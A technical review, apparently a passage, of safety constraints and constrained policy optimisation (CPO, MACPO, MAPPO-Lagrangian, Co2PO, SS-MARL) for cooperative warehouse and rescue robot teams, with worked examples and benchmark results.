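# Safety constraints and constrained policy optimisation for cooperative robot teams in warehouses and disaster response

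## What does a safety constraint on a robot team require?

A cooperative robot team is a group of robots that share a task and a workspace, such as a fleet that carries goods across a warehouse or a few ground vehicles and drones that search a collapsed building. A safety constraint on such a team limits what may happen while the robots work. They must not hit each other or a person, block each other permanently, or run out of power far from the charger. Engineers impose such limits by training the robots under them, by correcting unsafe commands at run time, or by planning routes that cannot conflict. Each approach first needs an exact statement of the limit, and limits that look similar when written down can permit very different behaviour.

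Safety limits are easier to write for warehouses than for disaster response, because the operator has a map, knows roughly where every robot is, and can direct the whole fleet from one computer over a reliable network. Orders keep coming, so operators measure success by throughput, the number of tasks completed per unit of time. The difficulty is crowding, which becomes harder to manage as warehouses move to robots that choose more of their own movements. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that fixed rules only work if somebody has foreseen every situation.

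A rescue team starts with almost none of these advantages. It is small and combines different types of robot, perhaps two tracked robots and a drone. The map is missing, or wrong because the building has shifted. Concrete and distance cut the radio link, so a robot may have to make decisions using only its own sensors.

### Policies, rewards and costs

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its actions from what it observes. The team's joint policy consists of every robot's own policy. At each time step, every robot picks an action, and the actions together change the state of the world. The team receives a reward, a number that is high when the task goes well, and a separate cost, a number that counts unsafe events such as collisions. A run is one complete attempt at the task.

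No robot sees the whole state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which each robot acts only on its own observations and the team shares one reward. Its policies normally use a robot's whole history, not just its latest reading. For example, a robot that saw a teammate turn into an aisle five seconds ago should still treat the aisle as occupied when the teammate is out of view.

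The problem is very large because a policy must assign an action to every history a robot can face. Suppose two robots each have five actions (wait, or move in one of four directions) and a sensor that reports only "clear" or "blocked", and each run lasts four steps. Each robot can face 15 histories, so it has 5<sup>15</sup>, or about 30 billion, possible policies. The pair has about 10<sup>21</sup> joint policies, which is too many to check one by one for safety.

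To bring safety into the picture, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, formulated the team's problem as a *constrained Markov game*. It has a set of robots, the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which joint actions lead from one state to the next, and one reward $r$ for the whole team. Each robot $i$ also has its own cost functions $c^i_j$, each with a limit $d^i_j$. The problem is then

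$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, c^i_j(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le d^i_j\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

Here $\pi$ is the joint policy, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the actions of all robots together, and $a^i_t$ is the action of robot $i$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the joint policy could produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later events count for less. A joint policy is *feasible* if it keeps every cost within its limit, and the aim is to find the feasible joint policy with the highest reward.

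Gu and colleagues assume that every robot sees the full state, which suits a well-instrumented warehouse better than a disaster site. The more recent *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) and *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) instead give each robot only its own observations. Both give the team a single shared cost.

Discounting makes less sense for collisions than for rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 300 counts only about 5% as much as one at the start, so a team can keep its discounted total under the limit by having its collisions late. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by summing their constraint cost without a discount.

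### Training together, acting alone

When no robot sees enough to judge the joint policy, the usual approach is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, normally in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use the true state and every robot's observations and actions. Many methods use this information to train a central critic, a function that estimates how well the whole team will do, and then use its estimates to improve each robot's policy. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic evaluates $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ or $V(s)$, while robot $i$ draws its action from $\pi_i(\cdot\mid o_i)$, where $o_i$ is its own observation. After training, the robots no longer need the critic, and each acts on its own observations and any messages it receives.

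Amato describes two alternatives. Central control at run time can perform better, but it assumes fast, free and perfect communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions at every step. Fully separate learning needs no central phase, but each robot must learn while its teammates are also changing.

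The middle course has a safety drawback because the critic had every robot's position as an input during training, but the robots on the floor do not. A team can learn in simulation to keep its collision cost low and still have no way to check, once it is running, that its next joint action is safe.

### Four ways to write "do not collide"

The simplest is a *penalty in the reward*. The designer subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and trains on the result:

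$$r_\lambda(s,\mathbf{a}) = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - \lambda\, c(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

This formula sets no limit on collisions, so the collision rate is whatever training produces. Suppose that rushing a crossing gains 2 units of reward and adds three percentage points to the chance of a collision. With a weight of 50, the expected penalty is 1.5, and the robots rush. With a weight of 100, it is 3, and they wait. The designer has to find the right weight by trial and error, and find it again when the layout changes. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) object in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that weighted penalties do not guarantee any limit. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) write in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such penalties are also not enough to verify that a policy is safe after deployment.

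An *average-cost constraint* turns this around. The designer chooses the number $d$, and the training algorithm searches for the trade-off that respects it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\le d.$$

This is the constraint in the Markov game above and the field's default. Kushwaha and colleagues assume it in their survey unless they state otherwise. It limits the average over many runs rather than any single run, so individual violations remain possible, as Amato notes. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks three levels of safety and puts average-cost limits and penalties in the lowest, described as "constraint satisfaction encouraged".

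A *chance constraint* limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a run. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a set $\mathcal{C}$ of safe states and a tolerated risk $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t\in\mathcal{C}\ \text{for all } t=0,\dots,T\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

The words "for all" matter because they make the constraint apply to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues give a version that applies to each step separately, which is much weaker in practice. If a robot is safe with probability 99.9% at each of 1,000 steps, and the steps are independent, it has only a 37% chance of staying safe for the whole run.

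Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) state in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the average to 0.01 unsafe steps per run, counted without a discount, therefore keeps the chance of an unsafe run to 1% or less. However, a low chance of an unsafe run does not guarantee a low average. If a team jams against a rack for 200 steps in one run out of 2,000, and 99.95% of its runs are clean, it still averages 0.1 unsafe steps per run, ten times the 0.01 limit.

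A *hard constraint* allows no violation at any step of any run:

$$c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\le 0\quad\text{for every } t,\ \text{with probability } 1.$$

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) imposes a requirement of this kind on robots that act on local observations alone. Some limits that apply at each step are not hard. Wachi and colleagues also list a formulation that caps the *expected* cost at each step, and a team can meet this cap and still collide occasionally.

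Hard constraints hold only under stated assumptions, usually about how the robots move and what they can sense. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers them appropriate where a single violation would be catastrophic, but notes that they require an accurate model and make robots somewhat more cautious than necessary. It recommends training with soft limits and adding a hard filter, such as a shield or barrier function, at run time. This is sensible for a warehouse, but in a collapsed building nobody has the accurate model that the filter needs.

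### Ten collisions a day

In a simple example, each run is one meeting of two robots at an aisle crossing. A collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the limit on expected undiscounted cost is 0.01 per run. A team at this limit passes without contact in 99 of 100 meetings on average, but at 1,000 runs a day it averages 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 collisions a day and still satisfies the constraint. If the runs are independent, such a team goes a full day without a collision about once in 63 years.

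A chance constraint with $\delta=0.01$ would permit the same ten collisions, because each run here has at most one, so the average number of collisions per run equals the probability of a collision. A hard constraint would permit no collisions.

The designer could tighten the limit, but a tighter limit is harder to verify. One expected collision a year means a limit of about 0.0000027 per run. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, a tester needs about 1.1 million runs in a row without a collision, or three years of traffic at this crossing. A simulator can produce those runs sooner, but the result may not hold at the real crossing. Whether ten collisions a day is too many also depends on what collides. Collisions between slow carts with rubber bumpers may be a maintenance matter, but contact with a person is unacceptable.

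### Why each robot cannot be safe on its own

Robots A and B collide if both enter the crossing, but either can enter safely if the other waits. Adalat and colleagues use a two-agent example with this structure, in which each agent chooses 0 or 1 and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. If 1 means "enter" and 0 means "wait", a rule that lets a robot enter only when entering is safe *whatever the other does* makes both robots wait. It allows only (0, 0) and rules out (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are also safe.

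Having the robots choose at random is not much better. If each enters with probability $p$, independently of the other, they collide with probability $p^2$. The limit of 0.01 then caps $p$ at 0.1, and even at that limit neither robot enters in 81 meetings out of 100. If the robots instead agree that A always goes first, one robot enters every time and the collision probability is zero. The improvement comes entirely from the agreement, which neither robot's policy contains alone. Adalat and colleagues propose a repair of this kind, in which B takes on an explicit obligation to wait and A may rely on it.

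A designer can define safety costs for individual robots or for the whole team. In the game of Gu and colleagues, a robot's cost depends on the state and that robot's own action, so a teammate's action affects that cost only through the state that follows. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, argue that safety is "inherently a team-level concept", since one collision can make the entire team fail. They define costs $c_j(s,\mathbf{a})$ on the joint action, with one limit for the team. They acknowledge that estimating a joint cost requires information from every robot, so it scales worse than separate limits.

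A shared cost also does not identify which robot should change course. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three warehouse robots carrying one large load towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep going. If training penalises all three equally, their corrections conflict and the load does not move.

### The team that never moves

That standstill is a *deadlock*, a state in which robots wait for each other and none can move. The classic account, by Coffman and colleagues in 1971, lists four conditions for deadlock between computer processes. Two robots facing each other in a narrow aisle meet all four: each patch of floor holds only one robot, each robot keeps its patch while it waits for the next, nothing can take that patch away, and each is waiting for the patch the other holds. Path-finding methods for warehouse fleets aim to prevent this circular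 waiting.

Collision avoidance can cause deadlocks. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses robots whose controllers keep them apart by limiting their movements, and finds that these limits can make the robots stall before they reach their goals. The stalls occur on the boundary of the safe set, where the robots are as close together as the constraint allows.

A team can satisfy a limit on collisions by doing nothing. If it never leaves its chargers, its collision cost is zero in every run, so it meets average-cost, chance and hard constraints alike, but it delivers nothing. In a constrained Markov game, only the reward encourages the team to move, and during training that incentive can be too weak. Aydeniz and colleagues observe that constraints suppress exploration, so learners tend to favour safety at the expense of the task. A collision count therefore means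 little without a task measure, such as throughput in a warehouse or the area searched in a ruin. Standing still may also be unsafe for a rescue team, because a drone that hovers while it waits for a clear passage uses up the charge it needs to fly out.

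## How does constrained policy optimisation train a team?

Constrained policy optimisation adjusts a team's policies in small steps to find ones that satisfy the average-cost constraints. A learning algorithm runs the current policies in a simulator and estimates how small changes to them would affect the reward and the costs. It then makes the change that should raise the reward most without pushing any cost past its limit, and repeats the process with the new policies.

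### The single-robot method

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) develops the method, CPO, for one robot. Measuring the cost of a changed policy requires running it, and there are too many possible changes to run them all, so CPO predicts the cost from runs of the current policy. The prediction is good only for policies that behave much like the current one, so each update must stay inside a trust region, which limits how far the policy may move. CPO measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

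Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly one such update can go wrong:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $J_C$ is the expected discounted cost, $d$ is its limit, $\delta$ is the size of the trust region and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's actions could change the expected future cost in the worst state. With the settings used in the experiments, $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about 5,600 times $\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200. With a limit of 10, the bound is higher than this maximum, and so gives no information, once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.034.

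CPO did much better in practice than this bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid to run in circles without leaving a safe zone. They also trained the point and the ant to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every task. When they instead trained the ant with a fixed penalty in the reward, a weight of 1 was too small to prevent huge costs, and with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward. Researchers still build on CPO, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

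### Credit for a joint action

In a team, the effect of one robot's action depends on what the others do. Gu and colleagues extended CPO to teams as Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation, or MACPO. Their method relies on the *advantage* of a joint action, which is how much better the team does by taking that action now than by following its current policy as usual:

$$A(s,\mathbf{a})=Q(s,\mathbf{a})-V(s).$$

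$V(s)$ is the total reward the team can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ is what it can expect if it first takes the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. For robots taken in any order $i_1,\dots,i_n$, the joint advantage splits exactly into one part per robot:

$$A(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{h=1}^{n}A^{i_h}\big(s,\mathbf{a}^{i_1,\dots,i_{h-1}},a^{i_h}\big).$$

Each part is the gain from one robot's action, given the actions of the robots before it and averaged over what the robots after it might do.

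Two robots, A and B, meet at an aisle crossing. The team earns 1 if exactly one of them enters and 0 otherwise. Each currently enters half the time, so the expected reward is 0.5. If A enters and B waits, A's part of the advantage is zero, because B was equally likely to enter or wait and the expected reward stays at 0.5 when only A's action is fixed. B's part is 0.5, because once A has entered, B's waiting raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. If B had also entered, its part would have been −0.5.

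MACPO updates the robots one after another because of this split. Suppose instead that each robot enters only 10% of the time. Each will find that entering earns 0.9 on average and waiting only 0.1. If both make a large change at once, they both start entering and jam the crossing. If A changes first, B calculates its update against A's new policy and learns to wait.

MACPO draws a new random order for every round of updates. It does not need fresh runs for each robot. After robot A's update, the algorithm multiplies each recorded advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action A took. This makes the old data approximate what robot B would see if A already followed its new policy.

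### Keeping each cost under its limit

Rewards are shared in this game, but each robot has its own costs. When the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$, Gu and colleagues bound the $j$-th cost of robot $i$ by

$$J^i_j(\bar\pi)\ \le\ J^i_j(\pi)+L^i_j(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i_j\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i_j=\frac{4\gamma\,\max_{s,a^i}|A^i_j(s,a^i)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

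The first term on the right is the current expected cost. The second, the *surrogate cost*, is the predicted change if robot $i$ meets the same states as before but chooses its actions by its new policy. The last term allows for error in that prediction. It adds up how much each robot's policy has changed, measured in the state where it changed most, because a change in any robot's policy can alter the states robot $i$ meets.

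The surrogate cost of robot $i$ does not depend on its teammates' new policies, so each robot can check its own limits. Teammates still matter through the last term. If A changes its behaviour a lot, B's cost could rise even though B has changed nothing. Before each robot's update, the algorithm therefore calculates the largest policy change that cannot push any teammate past its limit. Robots that update later are restricted to whatever margin the earlier updates left.

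The bound also assumes that each robot's cost depends only on the state and its own action. This assumption suits a robot that scrapes a wall better than two robots that carry one load, because each carrier's movement drags the other. Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give two four-legged robots a single shared cost that counts contacts with obstacles and commands that pull the load in opposite directions. They split this cost between the robots in the same way as the reward, and a search procedure chooses how much of the team's cost allowance each robot gets. A robot with a larger share can make larger changes to its policy, so it may take the lead in steering.

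### One update in numbers

A policy is normally a neural network with thousands of parameters, so the exact problem is too hard to solve at every step. MACPO follows CPO in replacing the reward and cost by straight-line approximations and the policy distance by a quadratic one. For one robot with one cost, the problem becomes

$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$

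The vector $x$ is the change in the parameters. The gradients $g$ and $b$ are the rates at which the reward and the cost change with each parameter. The number $e$ is the current cost minus its limit, so it is negative when the cost is below the limit. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the robot's behaviour responds to changes in the parameters.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix, $g=(1,0)$, $b=(1,1)$, $e=-0.1$ and $\delta=0.02$. Raising the first parameter increases both reward and cost, while raising the second increases only cost. The trust region is a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\times0.02}=0.2$.

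Without the cost limit, the best step is $(0.2,0)$, which would add 0.2 to the cost when there is room for only 0.1. Halving the step to $(0.1,0)$ would respect the limit but also halve the gain in reward. The best permitted step is where the line $x_1+x_2=0.1$ meets the circle, at about $(0.182,-0.082)$. It adds exactly 0.1 to the cost and keeps 91% of the unconstrained gain, because lowering the second parameter reduces the cost without reducing the reward.

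With thousands of parameters, the algorithm solves an equivalent problem, the *dual*, which has one unknown for each cost limit and one for the trust region:

$$\min_{\eta,\lambda\ge0}\ \frac{1}{2\eta}(g-\lambda b)^\top H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)-\lambda e+\eta\delta,\qquad x^*=\frac1\eta H^{-1}(g-\lambda b).$$

In the example, $\eta\approx3.78$ and $\lambda\approx0.311$. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight that the update puts on cost. It would have been zero if the unconstrained step had met the limit.

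The approximations are never perfect, so the algorithm uses a *line search* to check the full step $x^*$ against the recorded data. It shortens the step until the reward estimated from those data is higher and the estimated cost is within the limit. If the full step fails here, the next attempt might be half of it, $(0.091,-0.041)$.

Sometimes an earlier update has already taken the cost over its limit. If the excess is 0.1, the same calculation gives the step $(0.082,-0.182)$, which removes the excess and still raises the reward. If the excess is 0.3, no step inside the circle can remove it, because the largest possible reduction is about 0.283. MACPO then ignores the reward and takes a *recovery step* straight down the cost gradient:

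$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

In this example, the update is about $(-0.141,-0.141)$. The predicted cost falls to 0.017 above the limit, and the predicted reward falls by 0.141. The next update can reduce the remaining excess cost.

### The theorem and the code

For the exact version of their algorithm, Gu and colleagues prove that the expected reward never falls from one joint policy to the next, and that every joint policy is feasible. In symbols, for every round $k$, robot $i$ and cost $j$,

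$$J(\pi_{k+1})\ge J(\pi_k)\quad\text{and}\quad J^i_j(\pi_k)\le d^i_j.$$

The proof assumes that the initial joint policy satisfies the safety constraints. The experiments started with policies that violated them, so the theorem did not apply.

The practical algorithm also departs from the proof in three ways. It uses a neural network's estimates from a limited number of runs instead of exact advantages, and the straight-line approximations above instead of exact cost constraints. It also limits the average policy change over the states visited, rather than the largest change in any state. This last substitution matters most for rare situations. If a robot seldom meets a blocked exit in training, it could completely change what it does there and the average would hardly move.

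The code allows much larger policy changes than the theorem does. One of Gu and colleagues' tasks has a cost limit of 1, and their discount factor is 0.99. If the largest cost advantage is also 1, then $\nu$ is 39,600. Even a team that incurred no cost could then change its policies by a combined KL distance of only 1/39,600, or about 0.000025, before the bound reached the limit. The code allowed an average distance of 0.0065 for each agent, about 260 times as much. Steps as small as 0.000025 would make training too slow to be practical, so the larger steps are a reasonable choice, but the guarantee does not apply to them.

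Gu and colleagues describe MACPO's constraints as "hard", which refers to how strictly each update enforces the limit. But the limit is on *expected* cost, so even the exact algorithm could accept the crossing with ten collisions a day as feasible.

### A multiplier in place of the solver

Gu and colleagues' second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, keeps the one-after-another updates but drops the dual problem and the matrix $H$. For a network with 10,000 parameters, that matrix would have 100 million entries. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead subtracts the weighted cost advantage from the reward advantage,

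$$A^{(\lambda)}=A-\lambda A_C,$$

and improves the policy on the result with ordinary gradient steps. A simpler device called *clipping* replaces the trust region. In the published settings, the algorithm gains nothing by moving the probability of a recorded action more than 20% from its old value in the direction that the data favour.

The multiplier has its own update. In its basic form, with step size $\alpha$ and estimated cost $\hat J_C$, it is

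$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat J_C-d)\big).$$

$\lambda$ rises while the cost is above its limit and falls towards zero while the cost is below it. A higher $\lambda$ puts more weight on safety in the next policy update. For example, with the published step size of 0.001, a cost 10 above its limit raises $\lambda$ from 0.78 to 0.79 after one step and to 0.83 after five. $\lambda$ acts like the weight on a penalty in the reward, but the algorithm adjusts it during training, so the designer does not have to guess it.

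A learned multiplier responds more slowly than CPO and MACPO, which recalculate the weight at each update so that the update should meet the limit. Gu and colleagues used five gradient steps per update and acknowledge that this can be too few early in training. How far the team exceeds the limit while the multiplier adjusts matters most when robots learn on real floors.

### Several agents in one body

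To test the two algorithms, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each task divides the joints of one simulated body among several agents, rather than simulating a team of separate robots. In one task, two agents each control four of an ant's leg joints. In another, six agents each control one joint of a running "cheetah".

The ant incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it is within 1.8 metres of a corridor wall or has toppled over. The cheetah incurs a cost whenever it is within 9 metres of a moving bomb. Neither cost counts collisions between agents, because the agents share a body and cannot drive into each other at a crossing. A companion set of tasks uses robot arms. In one version of its peg-in-hole task, each of two agents controls a complete arm. This is the closest either set comes to two separate robots.

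Gu and colleagues ran each algorithm five times, with different random seeds. Their two constrained algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, started from unsafe policies and quickly brought costs to zero or nearly zero. Three unconstrained algorithms, IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, went far over the cost limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the ant tasks it also earned more than unconstrained MAPPO, but neither constrained algorithm earned more than HAPPO on any task. HAPPO is the most informative comparison because it also updates agents one after another but has no cost limits.

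In later tests, MACPO, with its "hard" constraints, broke its average cost limit more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian, with its "soft" ones, reversing the expected ranking on safety. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, ran both algorithms on seven tasks in which agents control different parts of one robot's body under a speed limit. MACPO finished 3% to 30% over the cost limit on four tasks, while MAPPO-Lagrangian finished under it on all seven, usually with almost no cost. MACPO's approximations are a plausible cause, since Ji and colleagues note that those in CPO sometimes produce bad updates.

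Safety was expensive for both. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned between 28% and 60% of unconstrained MAPPO's reward, and MACPO between 22% and 53%.

These results show that the algorithms can coordinate many joints under a limit on average cost. They provide little evidence about a warehouse fleet, where separate vehicles compete for the same aisle and can block each other, or about a rescue team that loses radio contact. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulator may not transfer to complex real-world applications.

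### Warning teammates only when it matters

MAPPO-Lagrangian's near-zero costs also suggest that it is too cautious, since a team that is allowed an average cost of 25 but incurs almost none has probably given up reward unnecessarily. Patel and Truong attribute this to multipliers that react only after violations and then discourage exploration everywhere. Their method, Co2PO, keeps a multiplier but also lets agents warn each other before violations happen.

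At every step, each agent uses its own observation to predict the probability that it will incur a cost above a small threshold within the next eight steps. If the probability is high enough, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of its state, a learned "intent" vector, a number for how far it will yield, and the predicted risk. Before acting, each agent reads up to three messages from the teammates whose states are most similar to its own. A small penalty discourages posting, and the threshold for posting adjusts automatically so that agents post about 5% of the time.

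Patel and Truong compared methods by the best average reward each achieved at any checkpoint where its average cost was within the limit of 25. On four speed-limit tasks, Co2PO averaged 1,709, about 7% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,593, while MACPO averaged 738. Co2PO's average final cost was below the limit but much higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, at 12.3 compared with 1.5.

The average cost does not show how often individual runs exceeded the limit. On these tasks, between 29% and 45% of Co2PO's evaluation runs did, compared with none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's. This share appears to include evaluations from early in training. On one task, unconstrained MAPPO ended with an average cost of 667 but exceeded the limit in only 71% of its runs, which would be very unlikely if all the runs came from the end of training. Co2PO's average cost also peaked at 126 to 154 during training, five to six times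 the limit.

Removing parts of Co2PO suggests which ones help. On one ant task, the best permitted reward fell from 1,468 to 1,365 without the blackboard, and to 1,284 when agents posted at every step, so constant messages were worse than none. The reward fell most, to 566, when agents kept the messages but the risk prediction was no longer trained. The final cost also rose above the limit in that case.

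It is unclear whether these gains would carry over to robot teams. The speed-limit tasks divide one body among several agents, so an agent that "yields" there is a set of joints in an ant or a cheetah. The remaining three tasks are more relevant because the agents navigate a shared space towards goals. In the easiest, every method, including the unconstrained ones, had zero cost, so the limit made no difference. In the other two, every method exceeded the limit of 25 in every evaluation run, and Co2PO finished with average costs of 79 and 71.

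The blackboard also assumes that a message reaches every teammate immediately, which a rescue team cannot count on.

### Training three robots to run ninety-six

Most of these networks take an input of fixed size, so a policy trained for three robots cannot run on a fleet of thirty, and training thirty together is much harder. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) addresses this with SS-MARL, which represents the scene as a graph. Robots, obstacles and goals are points in the graph, and lines connect each robot to its goal and to anything nearby that it can sense or communicate with. Information passes along the lines in several rounds, and the network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The output for each robot is the same size however many robots there are.

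SS-MARL trains this network with updates much like MACPO's. It also extends the recovery step to robots that exceed several limits at once, such as one on collisions and one on battery use. If $P_j$ is the excess on cost $j$, the recovery step follows a weighted mixture of the cost gradients, with weights

$$\beta_j=\frac{e^{P_j}}{\sum_{q:\,P_q>0}e^{P_q}}\quad\text{if }P_j>0,\qquad \beta_j=0\ \text{otherwise}.$$

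With excesses of 1 and 3, the weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. The formula uses raw numbers, so a designer who measures one cost in collisions and another in watt-hours would need to put them on a common scale first.

Du and colleagues tested separate simulated robots that each had to reach their own goal among obstacles, a task closer to warehouse work than controlling a divided ant is. The limit was one expected collision per robot in each run. They compared SS-MARL with a version of MACPO that has memory, and with InforMARL, which also uses a graph but puts a collision penalty in the reward. A run was a success if every robot reached its goal.

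| Method | 3 robots: cost, success | 6 robots: cost, success | 9 robots: cost, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | 2.06, 100% | 4.11, 93% | 7.00, 3% |
| InforMARL | 3.93, 98% | 11.65, 52% | 14.03, 0% |
| MACPO with memory | 7.72, 87% | 23.52, 0% | 38.20, 0% |

Du and colleagues report that SS-MARL met its limit, which implies that these costs are totals for the team. On that reading, SS-MARL averaged 0.7 to 0.8 collisions per robot. MACPO averaged 2.6 to 4.2, well over the limit, even though its robots had information about the whole scene and SS-MARL's had information only about their surroundings. Comparing SS-MARL with InforMARL tests the value of a constraint more directly, because both methods use graphs and the same sensing range. Du and colleagues increased InforMARL's collision penalty, but this did not make the robots safer and kept the reward from settling.

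All the robots in the table use copies of one network. When each SS-MARL robot had its own network, success with six robots fell from 93% to 38%. Sharing a network is easier for a fleet of identical carts than for a team that mixes tracked robots and drones.

Every method that trained with nine robots failed. Du and colleagues did much better by training SS-MARL with only three robots, then running the same network on larger teams without further training. With 96 robots, the success rate was above 90%, and each robot had fewer than five collisions on average. These runs lasted 200 steps, twice as long as in training, so the 3% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Fewer than five collisions per robot could still add up to several hundred across the fleet in a single run, and a limit that held for three robots will not necessarily hold for 96.

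Du and colleagues also ran the trained policy on real miniature vehicles, once with three and once with six, and saw no collisions. A motion-capture system supplied every vehicle's true position. Two short runs are too few to estimate a collision rate, and outside a laboratory the vehicles would have to estimate their own positions.

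## Can training alone bring violations to zero?

Training has reduced observed violations to zero in some experiments, but it has not guaranteed that they will stay at zero. Methods that use a Lagrange multiplier have particular trouble enforcing a limit of zero, and they can exceed looser limits for long stretches of training.

### Why the multiplier reacts late

A multiplier rises only after the team has exceeded its limit, so some excess cost always comes first. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) shows this delay by reporting costs at several points during training. Its method, CA-MAMBA, learns a simulator of the team and its surroundings, called a *world model*, and makes most of its policy updates on simulated runs. This reduces the number of real runs needed, which are slow and can be dangerous. CA-MAMBA trains the policy on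 predicted costs but updates the multiplier $\beta$ using the measured cost of real runs. It applies the usual update four times after each real run, so $\beta$ changes by $4\alpha(C_k-d)$, where $C_k$ is the total cost of that run, $d$ is the limit and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.00001.

In two of the tasks, a pair of agents shares the joints of a simulated ant or cheetah and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. The cost limit was 25 per run. These are the average costs over three training runs, which differed widely from one another:

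| Training steps | Ant | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| 500,000 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 700,000 | 53.1 | 22.3 |
| 800,000 | 82.9 | 37.6 |
| 900,000 | 32.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.4 | 16.6 |

The ant had no cost at first because it had not yet learned to move fast. By step 800,000, its cost exceeded the limit by about 58 per run, and each run raised $\beta$ by only 4 × 0.00001 × 58, or 0.0023. At that rate, $\beta$ would take about 430 runs to rise from 0 to 1, the value at which cost and reward have equal weight in the policy update.

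A larger step size shortens the delay but reduces the reward. With a tighter limit of 5, the cheetah finished at a cost of 18.2. A step ten times as large lowered the cost to 4.6 but cut the reward by 25%. Under the limit of 25, which the cheetah already met, the same change cut the reward by 55%. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, all six runs met the limit of 5 and earned about the same reward as with the slow multiplier. The world model's cost predictions were therefore good enough for this task, and the multiplier was the weak part.

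Shmueli and Shperberg also prove that the average excess over $K$ runs is at most $(\beta_K-\beta_0)/(4\alpha K)$, so the long-run average meets the limit if $\beta$ eventually stops growing. But if $\beta$ climbs from 0 to 1 over 1,000 runs, the bound allows an average excess of 25 per run, so the average total cost per run on these tasks could be twice the limit.

Errors in the cost estimates add to the problem. Each $C_k$ comes from a single run, so one lucky run lowers the multiplier even if the policy is unsafe on average. The world model's errors are less random, since its cost predictions were too low in 17 of the 18 training runs that Shmueli and Shperberg checked. Under the learned multiplier, they were about a third too low. A multiplier that followed predicted cost would therefore settle where the predicted cost is 25 and the real cost is about 38. When they tried this on the cheetah,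 the final cost averaged 87.

### When the limit is zero

If $d=0$, the term $C_k-d$ can never be negative, because a team cannot have fewer than zero violations. The multiplier therefore rises after every violation and never falls, so it can settle only if violations stop entirely.

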